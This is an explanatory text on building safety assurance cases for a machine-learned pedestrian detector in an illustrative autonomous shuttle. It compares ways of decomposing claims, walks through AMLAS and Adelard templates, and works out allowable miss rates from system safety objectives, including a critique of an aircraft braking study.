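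An assurance case needs more, and a list can be complete only for a particular Q. One way to check a list is to consider each way the detector could contribute to an accident, as identified by a hazard analysis, and ask which claim would then be false. If none would be, the list has a gap. For example, a claim about average accuracy can remain true while the detector misses someone in five images in a row. The reliability claim in the table would probably be false, because it concerns any three consecutive images. An author can therefore list all the right attributes and still miss a hazard by choosing the wrong measure.

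Whether the split is complete depends on Q, as privacy shows. Bloomfield and colleagues cite research in which sensitive personal data used in training could be extracted from a model's outputs, and they point out that methods for verifying learned models had not addressed privacy, fairness or accountability. None of the seven claims in the table clearly covers the risk of a stranger recovering passers-by's faces from the detector. That omission is harmless if Q is that the detector will not contribute to a collision, but it makes the split incomplete if Q is that the detector is fit for use on a public street. Even with a precise Q, the check is no more reliable than the hazard analysis, so "a relevant attribute is missing" remains a defeater for the side claim.

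### What the split is good for

When a claim about the whole shuttle is split by attribute, the resulting claims still cover the interactions between components. In the collision with the woman behind the railing, the camera, detector, planner and brakes all satisfied the claims made about them, but the functionality claim that the shuttle as a whole stops for a person in its path was false. A trial with a dummy behind a railing could have exposed the fault even if no one knew how the planner counted images. The disadvantage is that the claims are still about a whole vehicle on a real road, which is what made the original claim hard to support.

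The split also matches how specialists work. Evidence about the detector's functionality comes from labelled images, evidence about its performance from timing it on the shuttle's own computer, and evidence about its security partly from attempted break-ins. A security reviewer can examine the break-in attempts without first learning how the brakes work. Outside reviewers often divide their questions in the same way. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, observe that an assurance case tends to have a particular focus, such as safety, security, availability or maintenance. With an attribute split, a road safety authority can read the branch on the risk of injury from the shuttle, and a data protection authority can read the branch on what happens to its recordings.

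Even an incomplete list can remind developers of properties they would otherwise forget. Before showing practitioners their list, Lewis and colleagues asked which properties they usually test, or should test, in machine learning models. Accuracy and similar measures made up about 19% of the 128 answers, far more than anything else, while availability and privacy each came up once. The team has since built its list into MLTE, an open-source testing tool whose catalogue has at least one example test for each of the 30 attributes.

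## Which split comes first, and the platform and algorithm subcases

A case for a vehicle with a learned component usually needs both splits, because each of its lowest-level claims concerns one attribute of one part, such as the time the detector's computer takes to process an image. The shuttle's developers can divide the shuttle into parts and then list the attributes of each part, or they can list the attributes of the whole shuttle and then work out what each part contributes to each attribute. Bloomfield and colleagues started with the parts in their 2020 study of autonomous vehicles.

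### The argument for starting with the parts

Bloomfield and colleagues first consider starting with a split of the top claim into attributes such as timing and reliability, and they raise two difficulties. Some attributes, such as safety, may not be relevant to a component. Other claims about a component do not come from refining the vehicle's requirements and dividing them among its parts, but the author needs them to support other parts of the case, such as the argument about the supply chain or about the vehicle's future behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore divide the case into platform and algorithm before splitting by attribute.

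They envisage this arrangement for their own case, and they argue for it from the two difficulties without comparing two finished cases. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) report in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that the aviation literature gives practitioners relatively little guidance on how architecture affects the allocation of safety requirements or the ease of assurance.

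The point about safety is correct, but it is a weak reason to prefer one order. In a safety case, safety is the top claim, so it would not appear in the list of attributes below. It can appear there only if the top claim is broader, as in Bloomfield and colleagues' "system meets key properties". If the shuttle's developers divide a claim like that into safety, security and availability, they then have to divide "the shuttle is safe" among the parts. They don't have to write "the detector is safe", because a component's claim can concern a different property from the claim above it.

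The difficulty does rule out copying one list of attributes onto every component. Authors who start with the components are less likely to make this mistake, because they already know which component they are choosing attributes for.

The shuttle has clear examples of claims that serve other parts of the case. Its developers built the detector from a network that another company had trained on public images, so the case needs a claim about where that network came from. The detector also saves a sample of its images every day so that staff can later check whether the street has changed, although the shuttle would stop for pedestrians just as well today without them. Bloomfield and colleagues expect requirements like this because a learned component's performance may change with its environment, and someone then has to monitor it in operation and retrain it.

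If the developers start with the parts, both claims go in the detector's branch. If they start with attributes, the detector has no branch of its own, and neither claim is obviously about timing or reliability. The developers could add attributes such as "provenance" and "maintainability", or put a claim in one branch and let it support another branch as well, since a CAE case need not be a tree. Either way, someone who wants to replace the detector has to search every branch for claims about it.

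Both difficulties concern the step from a vehicle to its components. The conclusion also covers the step from a component to its platform and algorithm, which needs a separate justification.

### Why platform and algorithm

Bloomfield and colleagues give that reason in their discussion of verification. Engineers normally expect to work out what a program does by analysing its source code. This fails for a learned system, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The shuttle's detector could have the same source code whether the developers trained its network to find people or bicycles, because the difference would be in the weights. But the detector also contains ordinary software that reads camera images and does the network's arithmetic, and engineers have established tools for analysing that software.

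The algorithm subcase covers the design, data, training and behaviour of the learned function. The platform subcase covers the code, libraries, tools and hardware that train and run this function. In *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, an earlier article from the same project, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) made a similar distinction between the learned algorithm and the conventional components that support it. They warned that errors in those supporting components can spread and affect how the model works.

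This division has an unusually simple side claim, at least in outline. Let f be the function that training produced, so that f(x) is the set of marks that the network's weights give for an image x. Let g(x) be the marks that the shuttle's computer actually sends to the planner. The two subcases then establish these claims:

- Algorithm: f marks a person in at least two of any three consecutive images.
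- Platform: for every image x, g(x) = f(x), and the marks reach the planner within 0.1 seconds.

If both are true, the detector in the shuttle marks a person in two of any three images and does so in time.

In practice, g and f may differ slightly. To save time, the computer in a vehicle may store the network's weights with fewer digits than the workstation used to test it, which shifts the scores the network gives to possible people. Suppose the detector marks a person at a score of 0.50 or more, and the scores shift by up to 0.02. A person who scored 0.51 in the laboratory could score 0.49 on the road, and the detector would miss them. The developers can allow for this by requiring a score of at least 0.52 in laboratory tests before they count a person as found. The algorithm team then needs to know the size of the shift, which only the platform team can measure.

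A less obvious problem arises when the training tools prepare images differently from the program in the shuttle. For example, the training program might shrink each photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels, while the shuttle's program discards some of them. Both programs work as intended, and the computer may reproduce f exactly for every shrunken image it receives. But those images have rougher edges than any in the training or test set, so the test results may not apply to them. The side claim must therefore require that both programs prepare images in the same way.

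In 2019, Bloomfield and colleagues were unsure whether the existing CAE blocks were enough for combining claims about learned components, or whether authors might need new ones. A year later, they considered the decomposition block suitable and thought the new difficulties lay in reasoning and evidence rather than structure. The shrunken photographs support the later view, because the argument step has an ordinary form and the hard part is realising that someone should ask about pixels.

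### Two meanings of "platform"

Other engineers use "platform" for the whole vehicle. SCSC (2022), the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance on autonomous systems, has three levels, with the platform at the top. A platform delivers a capability to its end user and is typically an individual vehicle. The middle level, autonomy architecture, covers how developers build computations into the vehicle, including precautions such as sensor health checks. The lowest level is computation, which turns an input into an output.

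SCSC also distinguish a computation, which includes the supporting software and hardware, from an algorithm, which excludes both. In these terms, the shuttle is a platform, the detector together with its computer is a computation, and the learned function is an algorithm. The platform subcase mainly covers what must be added to the algorithm to make it a computation. SCSC published a fourth version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), with the same stated aim.

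The difference matters when companies exchange evidence. If the shuttle's developers ask two suppliers for "platform test results", one may send crash tests and the other a report on processor timing. Bloomfield and colleagues also use the term inconsistently. In the 2019 article, "platform" can also mean an early version of the vehicle on which a company tries out new technology.

### Fourteen cells

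Dividing the detector into two subcases and seven attributes gives a grid of 14 cells. The claims below are illustrative.

| Attribute | Algorithm subcase | Platform subcase |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The learned function marks the people in an image, in the right place. | The shuttle's computer produces the same marks as the tested network. |
| Performance | The network needs at most 20 billion calculations for each image. | The computer prepares an image and completes 20 billion calculations within 0.1 s. |
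| Reliability | In normal service, the function rarely misses a person twice in any three images. | The computer rarely crashes or calculates wrongly. |
| Operability | (empty) | Depot staff can start the detector, check its version and see fault warnings. |
| Robustness | The function still marks people in rain or low sun. | The code reports an unreadable image instead of crashing. |
| Availability | (empty) | The detector is running and ready for 99.9% of service time. |
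| Security | Changes to the scene, such as a patterned jacket, do not hide a person from the detector. | Nobody without permission can alter the weights, the images or the marks. |

The developers reach the same cells in either order, but they need different numbers of side claims on the way.

An assurance case that splits by architecture first needs three side claims: one that the two subcases together establish the claim about the detector, and one for each subcase that its attributes are enough.

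If they start with attributes, they need eight side claims. One states that the seven attributes are enough for the detector, and each of the other seven states that the platform and the algorithm together provide one of those attributes.

In general, for p parts and m attributes, starting with architecture takes 1 + p side claims and starting with attributes takes 1 + m. Starting with architecture therefore takes fewer side claims when there are fewer parts than attributes. For the shuttle's camera, detector, planner and brakes, each with seven attributes, starting with architecture takes 5 side claims and starting with attributes takes 8. For a vehicle with twelve parts and the same seven attributes, the numbers are 13 and 8.

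Having fewer side claims is useful because each one adds some doubt, and an error in any of them breaks the argument. But three side claims may take almost as much work to justify as eight. The single architectural side claim has to cover everything that can go wrong between the platform and the algorithm, in timing and security as well as functionality. An author who justifies it carefully may go through the attributes one by one, and so write much of what the seven separate side claims would have contained.

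Some of the eight side claims can also share a justification. If the shuttle's computer faithfully reproduces the tested network, that largely justifies the steps for functionality, reliability and robustness. Performance and security still need their own arguments. The step is trivial for operability and availability, because only the platform contributes to them. The eight side claims, including the claim that the seven attributes are enough, therefore need roughly four separate justifications, compared with three for the other order.

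### Empty cells

Availability and operability are empty for the algorithm because a mathematical function does not start, stop or crash, and depot staff cannot operate it. Bloomfield and colleagues raised the same difficulty about safety one level up. Here, the attributes make sense for the detector but not for one of its halves. This example supports their preferred order better than their own does, because an author who has already separated the algorithm can leave availability off its list of attributes.

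An empty cell still needs a written reason, because otherwise a reviewer cannot tell whether the attribute does not apply or the author forgot it. Writing the reason down may also show that the cell should not be empty. Suppose the network can classify an image as unreadable, and on clear autumn evenings it does so for twenty minutes while the shuttle drives towards the setting sun. The computer keeps running, so the platform's availability claim is true, but the planner receives no information about pedestrians during that time. The developers must either write an availability claim for the algorithm or make sure that its robustness claim limits how often it may classify images as unreadable.

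### When to start with attributes

Splitting by architecture first usually leaves developers with less of the case to revisit after a change. If they replace the network with a larger one, they have to reconsider all five claims in the algorithm column. In a case that starts with architecture, these claims are in one branch, and the change affects the side claim that combines the subcases and the side claim about the algorithm's attributes. In a case that starts with attributes, the five claims are in five branches, each with a side claim to check. A new computer has the same effect on the platform column. Learned components change often, so this is probably a better reason to split by architecture first than the number of side claims.

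Starting with attributes works better for a property, such as speed, that neither the algorithm nor the platform has by itself. Processing time depends on both the network and the computer that runs it. If the two teams write their performance claims separately, the algorithm team may report the number of weights in the network, from which the platform team cannot calculate a time. An author who starts with "the detector processes each image within 0.1 seconds" is more likely to notice that the subclaims have to fit together, for example as the number of calculations per image and the rate at which the computer performs them.

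Security can also be easier to argue as a whole, because an attack may cross the boundary between the subcases. Someone could break into the depot's server, which is part of the platform, and replace the weights file with one that makes the algorithm miss people in yellow coats but otherwise work normally. If the case divides security between two teams, the algorithm team may assume that nobody can alter the weights, while the platform team assumes that tests of the neural network would reveal any alteration.

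Sometimes the developers cannot choose which split comes first. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that autonomous vehicles often contain commercial off-the-shelf components, including some for image recognition. If the shuttle's detector arrives as a sealed unit, the developers can time it, test whether it detects people and try to break into it, but they cannot examine the network and the code separately. They can split the claim by attribute, but only the supplier can split it further into platform and algorithm.

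The order can also vary within a case. The shuttle's developers could treat timing and security as properties of the whole detector and divide everything else into platform and algorithm first. They would then need a side claim that the three branches together cover the detector.

### Trusting the evidence in either order

After their argument about order, Bloomfield and colleagues remind readers that the case's author must be able to trust the evidence whichever split comes first. Suppose an engineer reports that the shuttle's computer processes every image within 0.1 seconds. The report is evidence for the same cell in both orders, so if the engineer tested a newer computer than the one in the shuttle, the cell lacks support in both.

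Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build this point into their templates. They split the step from evidence to claim into two subclaims, that the evidence purports to demonstrate the claim and that it is trustworthy. An author can expand the second into a small attribute split whose object is a report, with attributes such as consistent, traceable and reliable. The author can then support these attributes with good process, competent people, version-tracking tools and adequate security.

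Repeating the argument that the evidence is trustworthy for each of the 12 filled cells would be tedious, and most repetitions would cite the same staff and version records. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that when the arguments are common across a case, the trustworthiness of evidence may deserve its own top-level claim. They also warn of a regress, because evidence about evidence has to be trustworthy too. The shuttle's version records may show that the timing report refers to the right computer, but then someone has to check those records. At some point, the developers and their reviewers have to agree that a fact needs no further support.

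### Three claims about each component

The evidence has to support three claims that Bloomfield and colleagues want for each component:

- its required behaviour and functionality are defined and valid;
- it behaves according to its requirements when deployed;
- it will carry on doing so for a future time frame.

They include these claims to connect the components to the top-level claims through emergent behaviour, meaning what the components do in combination.

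A requirement can be defined without being valid. The detector's requirement to mark a person in two of any three images was precise enough to test from the start, but it was not adequate for stopping the shuttle until the developers changed how the planner counts. A reviewer therefore has to look beyond a component to judge whether its requirement is valid.

Because the claim also includes the words "when deployed", tests of f on a workstation are not enough to support it. The platform subcase has to show that the detector in the shuttle behaves in the same way. The division into platform and algorithm fits most naturally under this claim and less well under the claim about requirements, which concerns what the rest of the shuttle needs from the detector, whatever is inside it.

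The claim about the future is the hardest to support by testing. A town may allow electric scooters a year after the developers finish their tests, and the detector may miss their riders more often than it misses pedestrians. If the developers respond by retraining the network, the old test results apply to a version that the shuttle no longer uses.

### Splitting by time

The 2021 templates have a similar structure for the whole system. Bloomfield and colleagues first replace the claim that the system is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets its safety requirements. They then split that claim by time, into the claims that the system meets the requirements at deployment and that it will meet them in future.

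They compare this with the three-part safety case that is common in UK defence. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 gives the argument that the system is safe by design, and Part 3 gives the argument that it remains safe in service because people monitor, install, maintain and operate it effectively. Autonomy makes each part harder. It may be difficult to write requirements that a system can demonstrably meet, or to support Part 2 with enough confidence. Part 3 may have to cover how risk controls work without a human operator. Designs may also change faster than reviewers are used to, which puts pressure on the sign-off process.

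The side claim for a split by time is that the periods cover the system's whole life. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that novel systems may go through several stages, from trials to operation with various limitations, so "at deployment" may not be a single moment. If the shuttle spends six months on public roads with a safety driver on board, its developers have to decide which of the two claims covers those months. A longer list of stages leaves less room for such gaps. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), written by an automotive working group for vehicles with high or full driving automation, covers development, manufacturing, operation (with deployment and maintenance), and decommissioning. It also has a separate claim about the product.

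Claims about the product should be kept separate because, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, the claim that a system will continue to perform as required is about the system's life cycle, not the system itself. The shuttle's developers can test the detector they have now, but not the one they will install in three years. They can, however, show that the organisation running the shuttle can deal with change. Bloomfield and colleagues divide this into claims that the agreed changes are adequate, that people have implemented them, and that the organisation detects the need for change and holds someone accountable. When scooters appear, somebody has to notice the missed riders, choose a retraining that corrects the problem, and install the new network on every shuttle in the fleet. The argument also has to cover the security of the update system, because an attacker could use it to install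 a harmful network. Bloomfield and colleagues add that engineers do not yet understand life-cycle assurance well, partly because they do not agree on what a model of a life cycle is.

It makes sense to split by time early, as the 2021 templates do, and to use the grid only for the detector at deployment. If time were a third dimension of the grid, the developers would have 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 cells, and the order of the splits would matter even more. Splitting by time, then architecture, then attribute would take 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 side claims, while splitting by attribute, then architecture, then time would take 1 + 7 + 14 = 22. The 14 cells for the future would also differ from the 14 for deployment. "The computer will process each image within 0.1 seconds in three years' time" depends mostly on whether someone times the computer again after each update, and the same retesting procedure would support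 most of the other future cells.

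## Deriving component claims from system requirements

Most of the claims made so far about the shuttle's detector were not derived from system requirements. The limit of 0.1 seconds for each image fits the stopping-distance calculation, but nothing supports the required failure rate of below 1 in 10,000 per hour. A reviewer could accept that the detector achieves this rate and still ask why it is the right one. To answer, developers need a chain of requirements that begins with the accident they want to prevent and ends with something they can measure on the learned model. The figures here are illustrative.

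| Level | Shuttle |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The shuttle keeps moving towards a person in its path. |
| System safety requirement | The shuttle hits a person at most 20 times in a million hours of service. |
| Allocated requirement | Failures to detect a person cause at most 5 of those 20 collisions. |
| Requirement on the learned model | The network misses a person in at most a stated share of images. |

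The first three rows concern collisions, which nobody can count in a set of test images, and the last row concerns images. Most of the difficulty lies in deriving the last row from the first three.

### The first two stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York, divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages, and the first two cover the steps from system requirements to component claims. In stage 1, engineers start with the system's safety requirements and descriptions of its surroundings, its architecture and the component's role. From these they work out what the component must do to control its contribution to each hazard, without referring to any machine learning technique or metric. In the example given, when a self-driving car is 50 metres from a crossing, its object detection component must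 identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position, a requirement that a component without machine learning could also meet.

The allocation depends on the rest of the system. If a laser scanner also detects obstacles, the requirement on the detector may be lower. Human supervision can also lower it, but the engineers then have to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The shuttle has neither a scanner nor a driver, so its detector's requirement can't be lowered for either reason.

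Stage 2 turns the allocated requirement into requirements on the model. For the crossing, every box that the model draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. AMLAS also gives examples of performance requirements. The model must place the specified feature within 5 pixels of its actual position and identify the presence of any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. For robustness, it must perform as required across a defined range of lighting and identify people whatever their pose.

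A developer can test against requirements like these, but they need careful reading. A detector that never draws a box meets the 10% limit. If "accuracy" is the share of all images that the detector classifies correctly, and only 5% of the images contain a person, a detector that never reports anyone scores 0.95, above the required 0.93. AMLAS warns against relying on a single measure for this kind of reason. It does not show how 0.93 or 5 pixels follows from the requirement at 50 metres. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey from the same university, acknowledges that AMLAS clarifies what developers need to demonstrate but does not give detailed methods for doing so.

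The translation is difficult partly because people used to do the work without written requirements. A bus driver doesn't need to be told how much of a child must be visible behind a parked car before braking. AMLAS calls the difference between what people implicitly want from a component and what its requirements state a "semantic gap". Society also leaves some judgements about acceptable risk to qualified drivers as they drive, whereas the shuttle's developers have to make those judgements in advance and express them as numbers.

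Stage 2 also includes validation, in which the engineers check that the model's requirements preserve the intent of the allocated ones. They can ask domain experts to review the requirements, or simulate a system that obeys them. For the shuttle, the outcome would depend on how the engineers distribute the detector's misses in the simulation. If the misses were random, most runs might end safely even with the original planner, but a miss in every third image would reproduce the collision with the woman behind the railing. The simulation should therefore include the worst behaviour that the requirements permit.

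Some allocated requirements cannot become requirements on the model. Engineers have to test processing time, for example, on the integrated component. AMLAS assumes that the allocated requirements are correct, and leaves the argument for this to the safety case for the whole system. A team could therefore follow AMLAS faithfully and produce a detector that meets the wrong requirement.

### Well-defined, complete and valid

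Each link in this chain can be tested against the side claim from Adelard's templates that a set of requirements is well-defined, complete and valid. Bloomfield and colleagues apply this test first to the requirements on the whole system and then to those on the learned component.

Well-defined requirements meet the usual standards for writing requirements, such as being unambiguous, consistent, verifiable, traceable and feasible. A complete set covers every applicable safety issue, including the hazards identified in the analysis, safety law and standards, and other rules that affect the design. A valid set reduces the risk to a level that is both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase from British safety practice. The second condition can require developers to reduce risk further after they have met a numerical limit. For example, if a cheap lens hood would halve the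 number of people the detector misses in low sun, they should fit it even if they already meet their limit.

The shuttle's reliability claim of 1 failure in 10,000 hours is fairly well-defined, since it specifies an event, a rate and a period. But it is not valid, because if every failure led to a collision, it would allow 100 collisions in a million hours, twenty times the detector's share.

"The detector shall find people early enough for the shuttle to stop" has the opposite fault. A detector that met this requirement would do its part in preventing collisions, but engineers could not write a test for it without knowing the distance, the shuttle's speed and how many exceptions to allow.

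A third set of requirements might set a correct and precise limit on missed people but no limit on false alarms. The detector could then meet every requirement and still repeatedly cause standing passengers to fall. Bloomfield and colleagues would probably call this set incomplete, though one could also call it invalid because the remaining risk is too high. They accept that the three attributes may overlap but argue that authors need all three to cover the issues.

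For a learned component, the test also applies to the data. Bloomfield and colleagues regard the training data and learning parameters as the source of most of the detailed functional requirements. Well-defined data then has correct labels, with bounding boxes that neither cut off part of an object nor leave a wide margin, and examples that represent the conditions in which the component will operate.

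Their workshops with industry experts produced a list of defeaters for this side claim. One is limited traceability. The shuttle's developers can trace the requirement to detect wheelchair users to labelled pictures and test cases, but not to the weights that implement it. They can show that the detector meets the requirement in those cases, but not in general. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest more testing, or a narrower requirement that states which cases the component can and cannot handle. Another defeater is that a quantitative requirement may be wrong, because people who understand machine learning metrics often don't understand risk.

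### How often may the detector miss someone?

The developers allow 20 collisions per million hours and divide them equally among the camera, detector, planner and brakes, so detector failures may cause at most 5. They can safely add up the shares even if components sometimes fail together, because the chance that at least one fails is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

They estimate that the shuttle encounters a person in its path twice an hour, and assume that it hits the person whenever the detector fails. The limit for each encounter is then

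5 in a million per hour ÷ 2 encounters per hour = 2.5 in a million.

They now need to convert encounters into images. In this simplified version, the planner orders a stop as soon as the detector marks a person in one image, and the person first appears 13 metres away. Because the planner does not wait for more images, the shuttle needs only 8 metres to respond and brake. That leaves 5 metres, or one second, in which the camera takes ten images. The detector fails in this encounter only if it misses the person in all ten.

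Let p be the chance that the detector misses the person in any one image. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is p¹⁰. Setting this equal to 2.5 in a million gives p ≈ 0.275, so the detector could miss people in 27.5% of images and still meet its allocated requirement. If whatever causes a miss in one image always causes a miss in the other nine, the chance of missing the person in all ten is p, which must then be at most 2.5 in a million. The two answers differ by a factor of about 110,000, although the collision limit, the encounter rate and the number of images are the same.

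Real misses lie somewhere between these extremes. Ten images taken within a second show the same person in the same coat under the same light. Imagine that the detector misses 10% of images at random, except in one encounter in 100,000, when a man in dark green stands against a hedge and the detector misses him in all ten images. Ten random misses in a row would occur only once in ten billion encounters, but the encounters by the hedge alone add 10 missed encounters per million, four times the limit. They raise the average miss rate from 10% to only 10.0009%, so a test that measures only the average would not reveal them.

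Misses are also dependent when the detector works worse in some conditions than in others. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a detector on a public collection of driving images and found that it detected about 65% of the people overall. In fog at dawn or dusk, they estimated that it detected 25%, based on only 22 people. Assuming independent misses, the ten-image calculation gives about 25 missed encounters in a million at the overall rate and about 56,000 at the fog rate. If one encounter in a thousand took place in such fog, those encounters alone would add 56 misses in a million. The fog estimate is very uncertain because the sample is so small, but the overall rate shows neither the poor performance in fog nor the uncertainty about it. Herd and colleagues propose making a separate guarantee for each situation and combining the guarantees according to how often each situation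 occurs.

The detector's allowable miss rate also depends on the planner's rule. If the planner needs two marks in the first three images, as in the revised stopping calculation, the detector fails when it misses two or three of them. If misses are independent, each with probability p, the chance of failure is 3p² − 2p³, and p can be at most about 0.09%. This is about 300 times stricter than 27.5%, before any allowance for dependence between misses. Waiting for a second mark protects passengers from needless stops, but it requires the detector to have a much lower miss rate.

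A derivation that ends with "the detector may miss 27.5% of images" thus relies mainly on the claim that the misses are independent, which needs its own evidence. The developers could avoid assuming independence by setting the limit on whole encounters, so that the detector may miss the person in all ten images in at most 2.5 encounters per million. This limit follows directly from the allocated requirement, but it takes far more testing to support than a limit on single images.

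### The aircraft braking study

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through such a derivation for an aircraft emergency braking system, adapted from an earlier safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues. As the aircraft taxis, the system uses a camera and a neural network to detect the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. It can alert the crew and apply the brakes, but the derivation covers only the alert.

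1. Pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs, so a faulty alert counts as a minor failure. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that could cause the faulty alert, gives missed signs a share of 4 in 10,000 per flight. Halving this to allow for an average of two signs per flight, and a four-hour flight, gives 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.
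3. The detector has twelve images in which to find the sign. This number depends on a taxiing speed of about 15 metres per second, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a detection distance of 85 metres. On these figures, reaction and braking take up about 66 metres, which leaves the detector a little over a second.
4. The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more.
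5. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more is given by the binomial formula:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves a margin: at that rate the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 in 100,000. In machine learning terms, the network needs a recall of at least 0.9, recall being the share of the signs present that it finds. To estimate the miss rate within 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error, the developers would need at least 26,393 independent samples.

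The derivation assumes that the camera works and is properly mounted, that the data reach their destination intact and in order, and that nothing in the scene resembles a No Entry sign. It covers only situations in which a sign is present. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic without an analysis of false detections, and leaves robustness to future work.

Pai also concedes that the images are not independent, since they come from one continuous video, but argues that this does not matter for setting a requirement as long as the developers later verify the component with realistic, dependent images. Random behaviour lies between the best case, where the network is always right, and the worst, where it is consistently wrong. On this view, the requirements meet the safety objective by construction.

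This defence seems too generous to the requirement on single images. If the network misses 10% of images and its misses always occur together, it meets the limit of 0.1 and still fails in 10% of taxi operations, 500 times the objective. Pai keeps a separate requirement that the whole component fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. Realistic tests against that requirement could expose the problem, but the requirement on single images would not have prevented it. In an assurance case, the side claim that a miss rate of 0.1 and the six-of-twelve rule together satisfy the objective would be false if misses were not independent.

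Adelard's test also reveals a problem with another of Pai's requirements, which limits the proportion of misses in a set of twelve images to 0.187. If the limit applies to every set, it permits two misses per set. But if misses are independent and occur at the permitted rate of 0.1, about one set in nine contains three or more. A network could then meet the miss-rate requirement exactly and regularly break this one, so the requirements are inconsistent unless the limit refers to an average.

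Despite these problems, the study shows each step from an aviation safety objective to a figure that a machine learning engineer can test, and it states its assumptions clearly enough for others to challenge them. The objective is fairly lenient because a pilot is watching for the same sign. The shuttle has nobody on board who could brake, and its limit of 2.5 in a million per encounter is 80 times stricter than Pai's limit per taxi operation.

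### Traceable requirements and current guidance

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, by Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at York (2025), covers a function with no such leniency. A car on a highway must stay within its safe driving area, with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour. They derive from this that the car's estimate of its sideways position must not be off by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive images. The requirements on the model that finds the lane markings include an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995, where precision is the share of reported markings that are real.

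Shahbeigi and colleagues account for dependence by modelling errors that grow from one image to the next, and calculate that the model would need an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then settle on 0.889, citing other safeguards in the design and the results of validation. This raises the permitted share of wrong classifications from 2.7% to 11.1%. The safeguards may well justify the change, but readers cannot check this because the full derivations are left to later work. The last step also replaces a limit on the largest position error with a limit on an average, which can stay low while a few errors are large. The study therefore shows that engineers can link every requirement to the one above it, but does not yet show that the lower requirements are strong enough.

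Their format for writing requirements is still useful. It has fields for the context, the metric, the threshold, the number of inputs over which the metric applies, the probability of failure and the confidence. An author who has to fill in the number of inputs can hardly avoid deciding whether a limit applies to one image or to ten.

Official guidance offers limited help with setting performance figures for a learned component. Pai finds that available aviation guidance does not explain how to derive these requirements from a safety objective, and committees are still drafting industry standards. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers road vehicles in general, so the shuttle's developers would still have to work out the figures for their own detector.

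### Claims with no parent

The detector's case also needs claims about the network's origin and about future changes in the street. Dividing the collision limit among the components does not produce these claims. They do not appear to derive from the top requirement, so a reviewer may wonder whether they belong in the safety case.

Some claims support an assumption in the derivation. The limit on misses, 2.5 in a million, depends on the shuttle meeting two people an hour. If a school opens on the route and the shuttle meets twenty people an hour, the limit falls to 0.25 in a million, and an unchanged detector may no longer be good enough. The operator therefore has to keep counting encounters. AMLAS requires engineers to make such assumptions explicit, either in the description of the environment or as additional requirements, which some industries call derived safety requirements. The claim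 about future monitoring then supports the assumed encounter rate, and therefore the limit on misses.

A supply-chain claim may support the evidence instead. If the shuttle's developers take test images from the public collection the supplier used to train the original network, the network may already have learned from some of them, which would make the measured miss rate too low. The claim that the training and test images do not overlap belongs beside the test report, as a reason to trust it.

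Contracts with suppliers can also affect whether an allocation is feasible. Bloomfield and colleagues include contractual issues among their defeaters and connect them with the scope of what each party supplies. The shuttle's developers might allocate requirements on training data to a supplier whose contract covers only a finished detector. The supplier could then refuse to show them the data, leaving them unable to support the claim that it meets those requirements. They would need either a different contract or a requirement they can test on the detector without seeing the data.

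In other cases, the missing parent is a sign that the top requirement is too narrow. While testing, the developers may find that the detector marks the life-sized people on advertising posters, which nobody foresaw when analysing the whole shuttle. AMLAS calls this emergent behaviour. It requires engineers to derive requirements against such behaviour where it may contribute to a hazard, and to feed what they learn from analysing the model back into the system's safety assessment. An emergency stop beside a poster can injure a passenger without leading to a collision, so if the top requirement covers only collisions, the developers should widen it.

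For each claim without a parent, the developers can ask what would lose support if they deleted it. If an assumption or a test report would lose support, they can attach the claim there. If the claim protects against an injury that the top requirement omits, they can add the injury to that requirement. If deleting the claim would not affect safety, as with a rule that protects passers-by from identification, it probably belongs in a case about a different property.

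### Can anyone specify a pedestrian?

All of this assumes that the developers can state what they want. Bloomfield and colleagues say that engineers use machine learning for some tasks, such as recognizing objects in live images, because no detailed specification is possible. Shahbeigi and Hawkins call "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept. If they are right, nobody can show that a set of requirements covers all pedestrians, so the side claim about completeness fails before anyone tests the detector.

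The objection combines two problems. One is that nobody can write down how to recognise a person from pixels. This matters less than it seems, because a requirement can describe the result without the method. For example, someone standing on the road can usually tell whether the detector has met the requirement "Mark every person in the shuttle's path within 12 metres".

The other problem is that people disagree about unusual cases and cannot list them all in advance. For example, they may disagree about whether a man lying under a blanket or a child inside a cardboard box counts. The developers can settle many such questions by going back to the hazard. The shuttle must not run over the man or the child, so both count. A person behind a shop window does not, because the shuttle cannot reach her. However, this does not help the developers find cases that nobody has thought of.

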